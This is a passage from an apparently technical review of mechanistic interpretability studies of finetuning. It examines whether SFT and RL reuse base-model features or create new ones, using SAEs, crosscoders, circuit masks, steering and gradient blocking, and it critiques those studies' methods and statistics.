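Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the features active in both models made up only 10–50% of those active in either. Each SAE allows 100 active features per token, so the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. They conclude that finetuning mostly changes when existing features fire and does not need new ones.

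This is good evidence that different dictionary entries fire, but weaker evidence that the chat models have no new features. The dictionary contains only base-model directions, so a new direction can only appear as a mixture of old ones. With 65,536 entries, that mixture may fit quite well. The overlap is low partly because the comparison used tokens selected for their differing activations. The chat models had also been through other training besides SFT.

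Whatever the dictionary can't express ends up in the reconstruction error, so an investigator who looks only at feature strengths would miss it. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* found that detectors trained to tell whether a document had been in the finetuning data did worse on an SAE's reconstructions than on full activations, but recovered much of the lost signal from the error.

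Training the dictionary on activations from all the models before freezing it can give features that emerge during training their own entries. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* The features that RL strengthened mostly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of equations.

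### Does drift go with lost ability?

Chopra did not test the finetuned models on any benchmarks, so the drift could be harmless. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, provide some evidence connecting drift to benchmark performance. They finetuned four models of about a billion parameters on a dialogue dataset at several learning rates, and compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general benchmarks, and their activations had rotated further from the base model's. For Gemma 3 1B, they also measured drift with frozen SAEs, and it correlated almost perfectly with the rotation, which they compute without a dictionary.

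That correlation makes it less likely that SAE drift is purely a threshold effect. It also suggests that measuring total drift is a poor reason to use an SAE, since a measure that takes less compute gives the same result. A dictionary's advantage is that it can be used to identify which features moved. Because the learning rate affected both drift and forgetting, the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

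*SAE as a Crystal Ball* tries to predict which subjects finetuning will affect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finetuned on LIMO, 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change measured with a frozen dictionary. Giving the original model worked solutions in its prompt identified 57 of those 100 features before finetuning. A score based on how strongly a subject involves the estimated features correlated above 0.7 with the size of the change in MMLU-Pro scores. But the paper calculated the correlation only on the subjects that changed most and least, which tends to inflate it, and the score doesn't predict whether performance will rise or fall.

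Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *From Weights to Features* because they changed the drift directly. They reduced forgetting by penalising drift, as measured in a frozen dictionary, during training.

### The null step

When a frozen dictionary fits the finetuned model badly, it can be trained a little further on that model, sometimes with little data. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that 5 million chat activations were enough to adapt a base-model SAE for Mistral-7B. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same step to diagnose the poor fit. If further training closes the gap in fit, the dictionary was out of date. If the gap remains, the representation has changed in a way that the adapted dictionary can't capture.

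Once the dictionary changes, however, movement in its features is no longer clear evidence about the model. This matters most for methods that train a new SAE at every checkpoint, initializing each from the previous one, as in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). Between checkpoints, either the model's changes or the SAE's additional training can move a feature's direction.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of code and data for an anonymous paper, separates feature drift caused by finetuning from drift caused by retraining the SAE. It retrains the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement must come from retraining. In one comparison at layer 18, retraining alone accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift, or 91.3% after a correction for features that had stopped moving, so only a small remainder could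 be due to finetuning.

An SAE's features can keep changing with further SAE training after reconstruction stops improving, even if the model stays the same. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the features found from different random seeds kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 epochs.

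Chopra used the same frozen SAE throughout, so comparing the base model with itself on the same inputs gives zero drift. The null step therefore doesn't cast doubt on Chopra's figures, and the noise control described above is more relevant to them.

### Comparing attention-head circuits

Attention heads carry information between token positions in a transformer. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. If SFT leaves features in place but changes which heads use or produce them, comparing circuits may reveal a difference that the dictionaries miss.

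Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. They found each circuit by learning a mask over the model's 576 heads. Each test case pairs an original chemistry prompt with an altered one, in which, for example, the molecule is different. The model reads the original prompt, but the output of head $h$ is a mixture of its outputs on the two prompts:

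$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{orig}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{alt}}$$

With the model's weights fixed, they then adjust the mask values $m_h$, between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x, \tilde a) + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer that the swap should produce. The second term penalizes every head that the mask includes, so a head stays in only if swapping its output helps enough to change the answer. Training pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, and the heads near 1 form the circuit.

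| | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | 265 | 296 |
| Base circuit retained after one epoch | – | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Base circuit retained after two epochs | – | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Retention expected by chance | – | 46% | 51% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the circuit sizes, since a random selection of 265 of the 576 heads would include 46% of any given set on average. RL still retained more than SFT, but much of the overlap would be expected by chance. In another comparison in the paper, SFT retained 52% and RL 68%, so SFT was only six points above chance.

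There is also no estimate of how much the masks vary between seeds. Learning two masks for the same base model from different seeds would provide one, much as the null step does for SAEs. If those two masks shared only 75% of their heads, RL's 72.5% would be close to the highest overlap expected from an unchanged model.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues produced the RL model by training the SFT model further with a variant of GRPO. If SFT had removed some heads from the circuit, RL must have brought some of them back, unless the difference comes from variation between masks. A second RL run starting directly from the base model would show whether RL avoids the disruption or repairs it.

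Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model forgot less even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation that closeness to the base model protects against forgetting, but the two results may be compatible because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance on prompts from the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues define it on the tasks used to test retention. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also don't give the benchmark scores for forgetting, so the size of RL's advantage is unclear.

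A more basic problem is that the masks were learned on chemistry questions. They show which heads the base model used for chemistry, not for the common sense, instruction following or coding that the finetuned model might have forgotten. Finetuning could completely reorganise the chemistry circuit without making the model worse at coding. To study a lost ability, an investigator should learn the masks on examples that test that ability and that the base model gets right.

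### Combining the methods

Shi and colleagues' crosscoders, Chopra's frozen dictionaries and these circuits all point to substantial internal change after SFT. But the three papers studied different models and tasks, so they can't confirm one another's findings about any particular feature. An investigator would have to apply the methods to the same pair of models to do that. Crosscoder and SAE features have no common numbering, but the investigator can match them by the direction of their base-model decoder vectors, although some features will have no good match.

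| Crosscoder result | Frozen-dictionary result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | The feature no longer fires on any text tested | SFT removed the feature, weakened it below the threshold or rotated it |
| Base-only | The feature fires as before | The crosscoder created a false difference |
| Base-only, with a finetuned-only twin | The feature fires in different contexts | SFT reused the feature |
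| Shared, with a low cosine | The feature fires more weakly | SFT rotated the feature |
| Shared, with a cosine near 1 | The feature fires as before | Any change is in how later layers use the feature |

In the last case, the natural next step is to compare circuits. The comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because a head can stay in the circuit while its function changes.

If both dictionaries indicate that a feature has gone, a fault in the crosscoder's training is a much less likely explanation. However, the two methods are not fully independent, because both use the same activations and rely on the assumption that features are fixed directions. When that assumption fails, both can produce the same error. Agreement also would not establish that the missing feature caused the loss of ability, since large weight updates could produce both.

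## Testing whether reasoning reuses base-model features

The methods so far can show that a feature survived finetuning, but only interventions can show that the new skill depends on it. In one intervention, called steering, an investigator computes a direction from the base model's activations alone and adds it to the finetuned model's activations as it runs. If this triggers the new behaviour, the finetuned model responds to something the base model already represented. The investigator can also try to rebuild the new skill inside the base model from behaviours it can already produce. If the rebuilt model does nearly as well as the finetuned one, finetuning added little besides a rule for when to use those behaviours.

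### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the steering test on backtracking. Their finetuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the base model on the same text and computed

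$$v = \mathbb{E}_{t \,\in\, \text{before backtracking}}\left[a^B_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[a^B_t\right]$$

which is the base model's average activation shortly before backtracking minus its average over all the sampled positions. The most effective positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and the most effective layer was about the 10th of 32.

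Adding $v$ to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations worked about equally well. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Since the same vector has this effect in only one model, the difference must lie in how the later layers use it. In the notation used earlier, the base model already had something like $\phi_i$, and finetuning changed the readout $r_i$. The vector doesn't work by directly raising the score of the word "wait". Vectors from later layers do raise that score, but they steer less well.

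Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than $v$ did. A model trained to backtrack may do so whenever something disturbs its activations, while the base model has no such tendency, so some of the asymmetry may have little to do with this direction. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that they capture the same representation. Other contrasts might give a similar cosine, though, because both vectors come from the same tokens and the two models are closely related. Computing the cosine for a few unrelated contrasts would show whether 0.74 is unusually high.

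The direction is also active across most text and doesn't reliably predict backtracking, so it is not a feature in the sparse sense used so far. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals the distilled model combines. Steering shows that the direction can trigger backtracking, but one would have to remove it to find out whether backtracking depends on it.

### Rebuilding reasoning from base-model parts

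*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, an ICML 2026 paper, tries to rebuild the whole skill. It first trains small SAEs on the activations of whole sentences from reasoning traces, which sorts the sentences into types of reasoning behaviour. For each type, it then finds a vector that can induce the behaviour in the base model, and a classifier decides when to apply which vector. The base model with these additions is a hybrid, and its success is the share of the performance gap that it closes:

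$$R = \frac{A(\text{hybrid}) - A(\text{base})}{A(\text{finetuned}) - A(\text{base})}$$

The paper covers nine pairs of models. The reasoning model was trained with RL in four pairs, with SFT on a stronger model's reasoning in another four, and with a mix of the two in the ninth. Hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the RL models but only 11% for the SFT models. The vectors also fitted the behaviours of purely RL-trained models much better. The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas SFT installs new ones.

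That fits poorly with the workshop paper's claim that SFT works through reuse. However, the 11% recovery is weaker evidence against reuse than the 76% recovery is for it. High recovery shows that the base model's parts were nearly sufficient, whereas low recovery could mean that the base model lacks the parts, that one vector per behaviour is too crude, or that SFT taught the model facts and techniques that no reasoning vector can supply.

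Another possibility is that SFT keeps old representations and builds new computation that uses them, which would make the two results compatible. Ward and colleagues' distilled Llama model was itself a product of SFT, and the direction it inherited from the base model worked only because later layers had learned to respond to it. Adding that direction to the base model does nothing, so a hybrid built from such directions would fail even though the finetuned model uses them.

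That new computation may be quite small. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, on 1,000 reasoning traces from R1. They allowed only the smallest possible change to each weight matrix,

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top$$

so that each adapted matrix can read one new direction $a$ from its input and write along one new direction $b$. The whole adapter has 448 such pairs over 64 layers, with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model. They compared it with ordinary finetuning of all the weights:

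| Benchmark | Base | Rank-1 adapter | Full finetuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores are consistent with 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the 73% rests on very few problems. Still, 448 pairs of directions seem unlikely to hold a complete system for solving competition problems, so the base model presumably already had most of the machinery. The experiment limits how much new computation the adapter could have added, but it doesn't show that the base model already used each direction $b$. Steering with the adapter's directions was inconclusive. They had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, where the model tended to write "Wait", which is another hint that large disturbances can trigger backtracking.

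### Evidence for new features

Other experiments seem to show that finetuning creates reasoning features. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, each paired with its base model. The paired models shared most features, but the 100 most specific to the distilled model included some for self-reflection and for checking a computation. Adding one feature's vector could make the distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", and adding another's made it reason more briefly. Steering did not make the base model correct itself.

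The paper also removed features that fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This lowered the distilled model's scores for those words but hardly changed the base model's. The test favors this result because it used only features with a norm ratio above 0.5. By definition, these features have longer vectors in the distilled model, so removing them should affect that model more.

Some of the features most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning text. The paper dismisses them as features for the word "wait", partly because they could not make the base model correct itself. But Ward and colleagues' direction also failed to make the base model correct itself, and the distilled model appears to reuse that direction. The crosscoder may have split a single reused feature into a base-only feature and a distilled-only one.

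*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* examined the 50 crosscoder features that most promote "wait" in the distilled Llama model and the 50 that most inhibit it. Many of these features were shared with the base model. The inhibiting group contained more finetuned-only features than the promoting group, as well as some labeled base-only. The base-only labels look doubtful because the method scores a feature by the effect of its vector in the finetuned model. A feature with no vector there would score zero and would be unlikely to rank among the 50 strongest.

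Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make the strongest claim that reasoning features are new. They trained an SAE on layer 19 of the same distilled Llama model and looked for features that fire on or near ten words typical of reasoning traces, such as "maybe" and "but". Of the 200 highest-scoring features, they judged 46 to be clear cases of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. To find when these features appeared, they trained another SAE on the base model reading ordinary text, then trained it further on the distilled model, on reasoning text, or on both in turn. They counted a feature as present if any of the SAE's vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

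| SAE trained on | 46 verified features present | All 200 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% | 6% |
| Distilled model, ordinary text | 0% | 9% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% | 17% |
| Distilled model, reasoning text (model changed last) | 60% | 78% |
| Distilled model, reasoning text (text changed last) | 51% | 73% |

The third row matters most, because the base model read the same kind of text and almost none of the features appeared. In the last two rows, every feature should have been present, since the original SAE had found it in that model on similar text, but the method still missed 40–49% of the verified ones. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the shorter additional training, and acknowledge that their cutoff can miss a feature that finetuning rotated. Missed features alone can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%, but a rotation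 could. Ward and colleagues' two vectors, from the same pair of models at another layer, had a cosine of 0.74. Ward and colleagues treat that as evidence of a single shared representation, while under Galichin and colleagues' cutoff it would only just have counted as present.

The last piece of evidence comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, who modelled the change in computation directly. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a block that processes every token position separately. Hu and colleagues kept the base model's MLPs frozen and trained a sparse network $T$ to supply what finetuning had added:

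$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{finetuned}}(x)$$

One experiment tested the adapter on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version, with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. It combined the distilled model's attention and embeddings with the remaining parts of the base model. This combined model showed little sign of reasoning until the adapter was added. It then wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained through distillation.

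A language model then sorted 7,000 of the adapter's features by the text they fire on. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues infer that more of the training's effect may come from domain knowledge than from mechanisms for reasoning. But the number of features of each kind is a poor guide to their importance, as their own experiments illustrate. They picked out 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total, that either promote words such as "wait" or fire on the fixed formatting of the prompt. Removing these features cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, while removing as many as 50,000 random ones had a smaller effect.

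Every adapter feature is new computation by construction, but it can use information the base model already computed. Hu and colleagues traced what caused the word "Wait" in one solution and found that the adapter features promoting it got most of their input from the base model's processing of the text and depended on very few other adapter features. This supports Ward and colleagues' conclusion with a different model family and method.

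### New feature, or old feature in a new role?

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods would describe the same change differently. For example, suppose the base model has a direction $u$ that represents "a result has just been stated" and a direction $v$ that represents "the text is about to change course", and SFT adds a single unit that reads $u$ and writes $v$, so the finetuned model reconsiders its results.

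| Method | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Steering both models with $u$ | An old direction triggers backtracking, but only in the finetuned model |
| Frozen base-model dictionary | An old feature, $v$, fires in new contexts |
| Crosscoder | $v$ may appear as a finetuned-only feature |
| Transcoder adapter | There is a new feature that fires when a result has been stated |

All four results would be correct. "SFT reused $u$ and $v$" and "SFT created a feature" are both fair summaries.

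The two claims differ if the new unit writes along a direction that the base model never used. An investigator can test this by trying to rebuild the new vector from a few of the base dictionary's vectors, with random vectors as a control. They can also check whether the base model's activations ever vary along the new vector on ordinary text.

Whether finetuning reuses $v$ or adds a new direction matters for forgetting, because reusing $v$ can disturb every base-model component that reads it. No base-model component reads a truly new direction, so adding one can do harm only if it overlaps with other features.

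### Do reasoning features do the reasoning?

Most of these experiments detect reasoning by its vocabulary, so the features they find may have nothing to do with getting the right answer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of features researchers usually select, which activate more on reasoning traces than on ordinary web text. For each of 20 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 59–94% of the features, depending on the combination.

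For each feature that passed, a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote counterexamples, both ordinary texts that should make the feature fire and pieces of reasoning that should not. None of the 196 features examined met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

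The 59–94% includes features with small effects. In the 14 combinations that the paper's main results cover, 25–65% of the features responded strongly, which Ma and colleagues define as a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations. They also cut every text to 64 tokens. The first 64 tokens of a reasoning trace mostly restate the problem and announce a plan, so the selection probably favoured features that respond to these openings. The criteria are also strict enough that a feature that tracks one kind of step, such as a proof by contradiction, would fail because it does not activate on other kinds of reasoning. Ma and colleagues found similar results with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but they chose the features by their own method, which may not have selected the 46 verified features.

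He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* by testing what such features do. They selected features that differ between a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for the answer alone, then suppressed the top 25 in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles. The average GSM8K answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens, so the model had not simply stopped writing out its reasoning.

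This effect is large, but it may not be specific to reasoning. The intervention subtracts the features' contributions at every token, at a strength tuned separately for each dataset. He and colleagues reported a random-feature control for amplification but not for suppression, so general damage to the model could explain much of the drop. Some answers may also have been cut off by a length limit. The same model's answers to GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests a limit of about 512. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, where answers averaged 479 tokens, they were often cut off, perhaps before the final result. Counting the unfinished answers would show how much of the drop this explains.

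Their amplification experiment has the better control. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they amplified one feature at the first generated token, after a prompt that asked for a direct answer. GSM8K accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% the model reached when asked to reason step by step. Amplifying random features instead gave 26.1% on average. The feature fired even less than usual when a prompt asked the model to restate the problem using the words "First" and "Next" but not to reason, so it doesn't seem to simply detect step-by-step wording.

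These two findings can both be right, because Ma and colleagues tested what activates a feature, while He and colleagues tested what the feature causes. In the Llama model, amplifying the feature made "Let" the most likely first word and lengthened the average answer from 17 tokens to 83, but the feature's strength was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. The feature seems to make the model start writing out steps, which then improve the answer. It can therefore be tied to phrasing and still have a large causal effect, even though the arithmetic happens elsewhere in the model.

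The reuse of a backtracking direction may explain distilled models' habit of backtracking better than it explains their higher scores. In the solution that Hu and colleagues traced, the model wrote "Wait" just after reaching the correct answer, 70. They found no meaningful contribution to "Wait" from the answer itself and no feature that checked the answer. When they removed the hesitation features from the adapter, responses shrank by more than half, but accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025.

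The gains from steering are inconclusive. Galichin and colleagues raised the AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 66.7%, but that result came from the best of ten features, and the difference is about four problems. The workshop paper's steering gain is smaller, at 3.46%. In a small test by Ma and colleagues, amplifying three features either left scores unchanged or lowered them, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The latter score is well below chance, so the intervention had probably damaged the model's output in general.

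### How reuse can destroy old features

In the examples above, the base model's features could in principle keep their old functions. Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in a simplified network, SFT can instead turn the neurons that detect an old feature into detectors of a new one.

The network has two layers, with one group of neurons for each task. Task $k$ depends on the input only through its component along a unit vector $\theta_k$, and the neurons in group $k$ start with weight vectors $w$ close to $\theta_k$. SFT then trains the whole network, including the neurons that serve other tasks, on a single new task $\kappa$ with direction $\theta_\kappa$. The training inputs are random, with all directions equally likely, and are labeled only for the new task.

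Let $m = \theta_\kappa^\top w$ be a neuron's alignment with the new direction. While $m$ is small, each step changes it by roughly

$$m_{t+1} \approx m_t + \eta\,c\,m_t^{\,p-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c$ depends on the neuron and its group, and $p$ measures how well the new task hides its direction. For $p$ above 2, a neuron with little alignment hardly moves, and one with a head start accelerates. The neurons meant for the new task begin with little alignment, because the network knows only that $\theta_\kappa$ lies somewhere in a subspace of $s$ dimensions. Their typical alignment is about $1/\sqrt{s}$. A neuron that serves a similar old task starts with $m \approx \theta_k^\top\theta_\kappa$, which can be much larger, so it reaches the new direction first.

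Awano and Suzuki's simulation uses $s = 128$, $p = 4$ and a similarity of 0.3 between the old and new directions. The new task's neurons start with an alignment of about 0.09 with the new direction, and the old task's neurons start at about 0.3. The pull toward the new direction grows with the cube of the alignment, which would make it about 39 times as strong for the old neurons. Their group is eight times as large, which divides the pull on each neuron by eight, so the pull on each old neuron ends up about five times as strong. In the simulation, old neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the new direction before the new task's own neurons had converged.

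The theorem states that, with high probability, such old neurons are almost perfectly aligned with $\theta_\kappa$ by the time the first of the new task's neurons is. It requires the following:

- The old neurons' starting alignment with the new direction exceeds a threshold of order $1/\sqrt{s}$. If they start out well aligned with their own task, this means that the two tasks are more similar than two random directions in the subspace would be. The threshold is higher when the old task has many more neurons than the new one.

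- The new task is hard to detect, with $p$ of at least 3, and the learning rate is small.

- The neuron's response has the right signs to be pulled towards the new direction and not away from it. A constant fraction of each group meets this condition under random initialisation.

An old neuron turns because its feature is useful for the new task. Its alignment with its former direction then drops from nearly 1 to about $\theta_k^\top\theta_\kappa$, or 0.3 in the simulation, and the old feature is lost. The labels contain no information about the old task, so training doesn't restore it.

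The theorem applies to a particular algorithm, and Awano and Suzuki expect that explicit regularisation could avoid the loss of old features. They also prove that a version of weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker, specialised one, preserves these features if their tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward. In this version, nearly all the inputs lie in the new task's subspace, so the updates have little effect on neurons outside it, and a transformation of the labels lets the right neurons learn faster.

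This setting is much simpler than real SFT, in which a transformer has many layers, predicts tokens instead of a single reward, and receives inputs that are never spread equally in all directions. The analysis also leaves out the training of the second layer, so it shows that neurons lose their old directions but not how much worse the network gets at the old tasks. The mechanism does agree with Masip and colleagues' simplified model, in which shared features are also at the greatest risk.

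If the same thing happens in language models, SFT on mathematics should do the most damage to abilities that resemble mathematics without being part of it. After SFT on LIMO, performance fell far more in engineering and physics than in business, which fits this prediction. But the collapse of Shi and colleagues' 7B model on CommonsenseQA doesn't fit, unless common sense shares more features with mathematics than one would expect. A more direct test would be to check whether the base-model features that weakened were the ones closest in direction to those that activate on the finetuning data.

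## Blocking feature changes during training

The interventions described so far act on models after training, so they can show that a reasoning model uses a feature, but not that training had to change the feature for the model to learn to reason. To test that, researchers can repeat the finetuning while keeping chosen features fixed, then see what the new model fails to learn and what it keeps that the original finetuning removed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, the NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper that proposed the split between reuse and suppression, bases its central claim on this kind of experiment.

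### The workshop paper's evidence

The paper studies supervised finetuning on chains of thought, which improved reasoning but severely reduced general performance. It uses a crosscoder to sort features into groups such as shared and base-only. It then identifies the features responsible for reasoning, using sparse autoencoders and Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each feature. Steering base models with these features improved their performance by 3.46%. Finally, the paper uses gradient blocking to stop training from changing chosen features. Blocking changes to the shared features eliminated reasoning entirely, while blocking changes to the base-only features preserved it. The paper concludes that reuse and suppression are separable, and that a model can learn to reason without suppressing base-only features.

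These results all come from the paper's abstract, which does not name the models, datasets or benchmarks, describe how the blocking works, give the number of blocked features, or mention random controls. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on these details.

The steering gain is small and hard to interpret. For a base model that scores 40%, a 3.46% gain could mean a new score of 43.5% or, if the gain is relative, 41.4%. He and colleagues found that amplifying random features also helped a little. In their tests, a feature selected on GPQA improved scores on GSM8K and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but not on GPQA itself, so an average gain of 3.46% could combine a large gain on one benchmark with none on another.

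A small gain would also fit the results in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), where Alibaba's Qwen Team tried to use steering to produce better answers for RL. They found that steering alone was not enough to get correct answers on tasks that need precise multi-step reasoning. Even a large, well-controlled gain would show only that the base model has features that help it reason. SFT might still improve reasoning in some other way.

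The paper also infers from its crosscoder that SFT repurposes the base model's reasoning abilities and does not create new ones. Crosscoders are biased towards shared features, as Dumas and colleagues also point out, so finding many of them is weak evidence for this. The hybrid models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* recovered only 11% of the gap for SFT models, which also fits poorly with pure reuse. The blocking experiment is therefore the most important part of the paper's case.

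### Selecting features by Fisher information

In statistics, Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on a parameter. To apply it to a feature, one treats the feature's strength $f_i$ as the parameter and averages the squared gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial f_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. A large value means a slight change in the feature's strength would noticeably change the probability of many answers. The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for every feature in a layer, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each feature.

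Suppose an investigator computes the gradients of two features on the same four answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A has four times the Fisher information of feature B. But raising A by 0.1 makes two answers more likely and two less likely, leaving their average log-probability unchanged, while raising B by 0.1 makes all four more likely. Fisher information doesn't show that B is the better choice for steering, because squaring the gradients removes their sign.

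A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a feature's strength, but removing a feature can be a large change. To a first approximation, removal changes the log-probability by the feature's strength times its gradient. If feature A has a gradient of 2 and fires at 0.1, and feature B has a gradient of 1 and fires at 3, removal changes the log-probability by about 0.2 for A and 3 for B. A feature that is off can have a large gradient, although removing it would do nothing. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of removal more accurately. This method averages the gradient over strengths between zero and the actual value, then multiplies the average by the actual strength.

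$F_i$ also depends on how the dictionary scales each feature. An SAE could represent the same feature with a vector twice as long and strengths half as large. The model would be unchanged, but the gradient would double and the Fisher information would quadruple. Scaling every decoder vector to length 1 before comparing features avoids this.

Finally, the ranking depends on which tokens count as the answer. If $y$ includes a long reasoning trace, a feature that controls whether the next sentence begins with "Wait" may rank highly without helping the model solve anything. The hesitation features that Hu and colleagues removed would probably rank highly for this reason. Restricting $y$ to the final answer would reduce this bias. The ranking is best used as a shortlist, because the investigator still needs to remove each feature and compare the effect with that of removing random features.

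### Projecting directions out of the gradient

Gradient blocking can work in several ways. A standard one is to remove the protected direction from the gradient before it changes any weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and $d$ is the feature's vector, scaled to length 1, the blocked gradient is

$$g' = g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

For example, let the gradient be $(3, 4)$ and the protected direction $(1, 0)$. The part of the gradient along that direction is $(3, 0)$, and removing it leaves $(0, 4)$. Training can still change the second coordinate but gets no signal to change the first. Some methods for training a model on one task after another also use orthogonality to prevent forgetting, including the one in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings* (2025).

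Projection also holds back features that overlap with the protected one. Suppose a second feature lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The original gradient pushes it with a strength of

$$0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 4 = 5.0$$

and the blocked gradient with only $0.8 \cdot 4 = 3.2$. Protecting one feature has cut the update to another by 36%. Because of superposition, most features overlap with many others, so protecting a few hundred could slow learning for thousands.

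To protect several features at once, the investigator has to remove every direction that their vectors can form in combination. If the columns of $D$ are the protected vectors and none is a combination of the others, the formula becomes

$$g' = g - D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top g$$

Even a correct projection of the gradient may not keep the feature fixed. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate separately, which can give the update a component along the protected direction again. For example, if the protected direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the projected gradient could be $(1.12, -0.84)$, which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate, so it is proportional to $(1, -1)$, and its component along the protected direction is proportional to $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. Weight decay can also shrink the feature, even when the gradient is zero.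 Projecting the final weight update, after Adam and weight decay, prevents both effects for the weights that write directly along the feature.

The feature's firing can still change indirectly. If the feature responds to a signal from an earlier layer, and training strengthens that signal for some other reason, the feature will fire in new contexts even though no gradient passed through it.

This projection also doesn't stop later layers from using the feature differently, as they seem to do with Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction. A model that learned to reason despite the block could therefore still depend on the protected feature. If it failed to learn to reason, finetuning probably needed to change more than how later layers use the feature, unless the block had prevented the model from learning at all.

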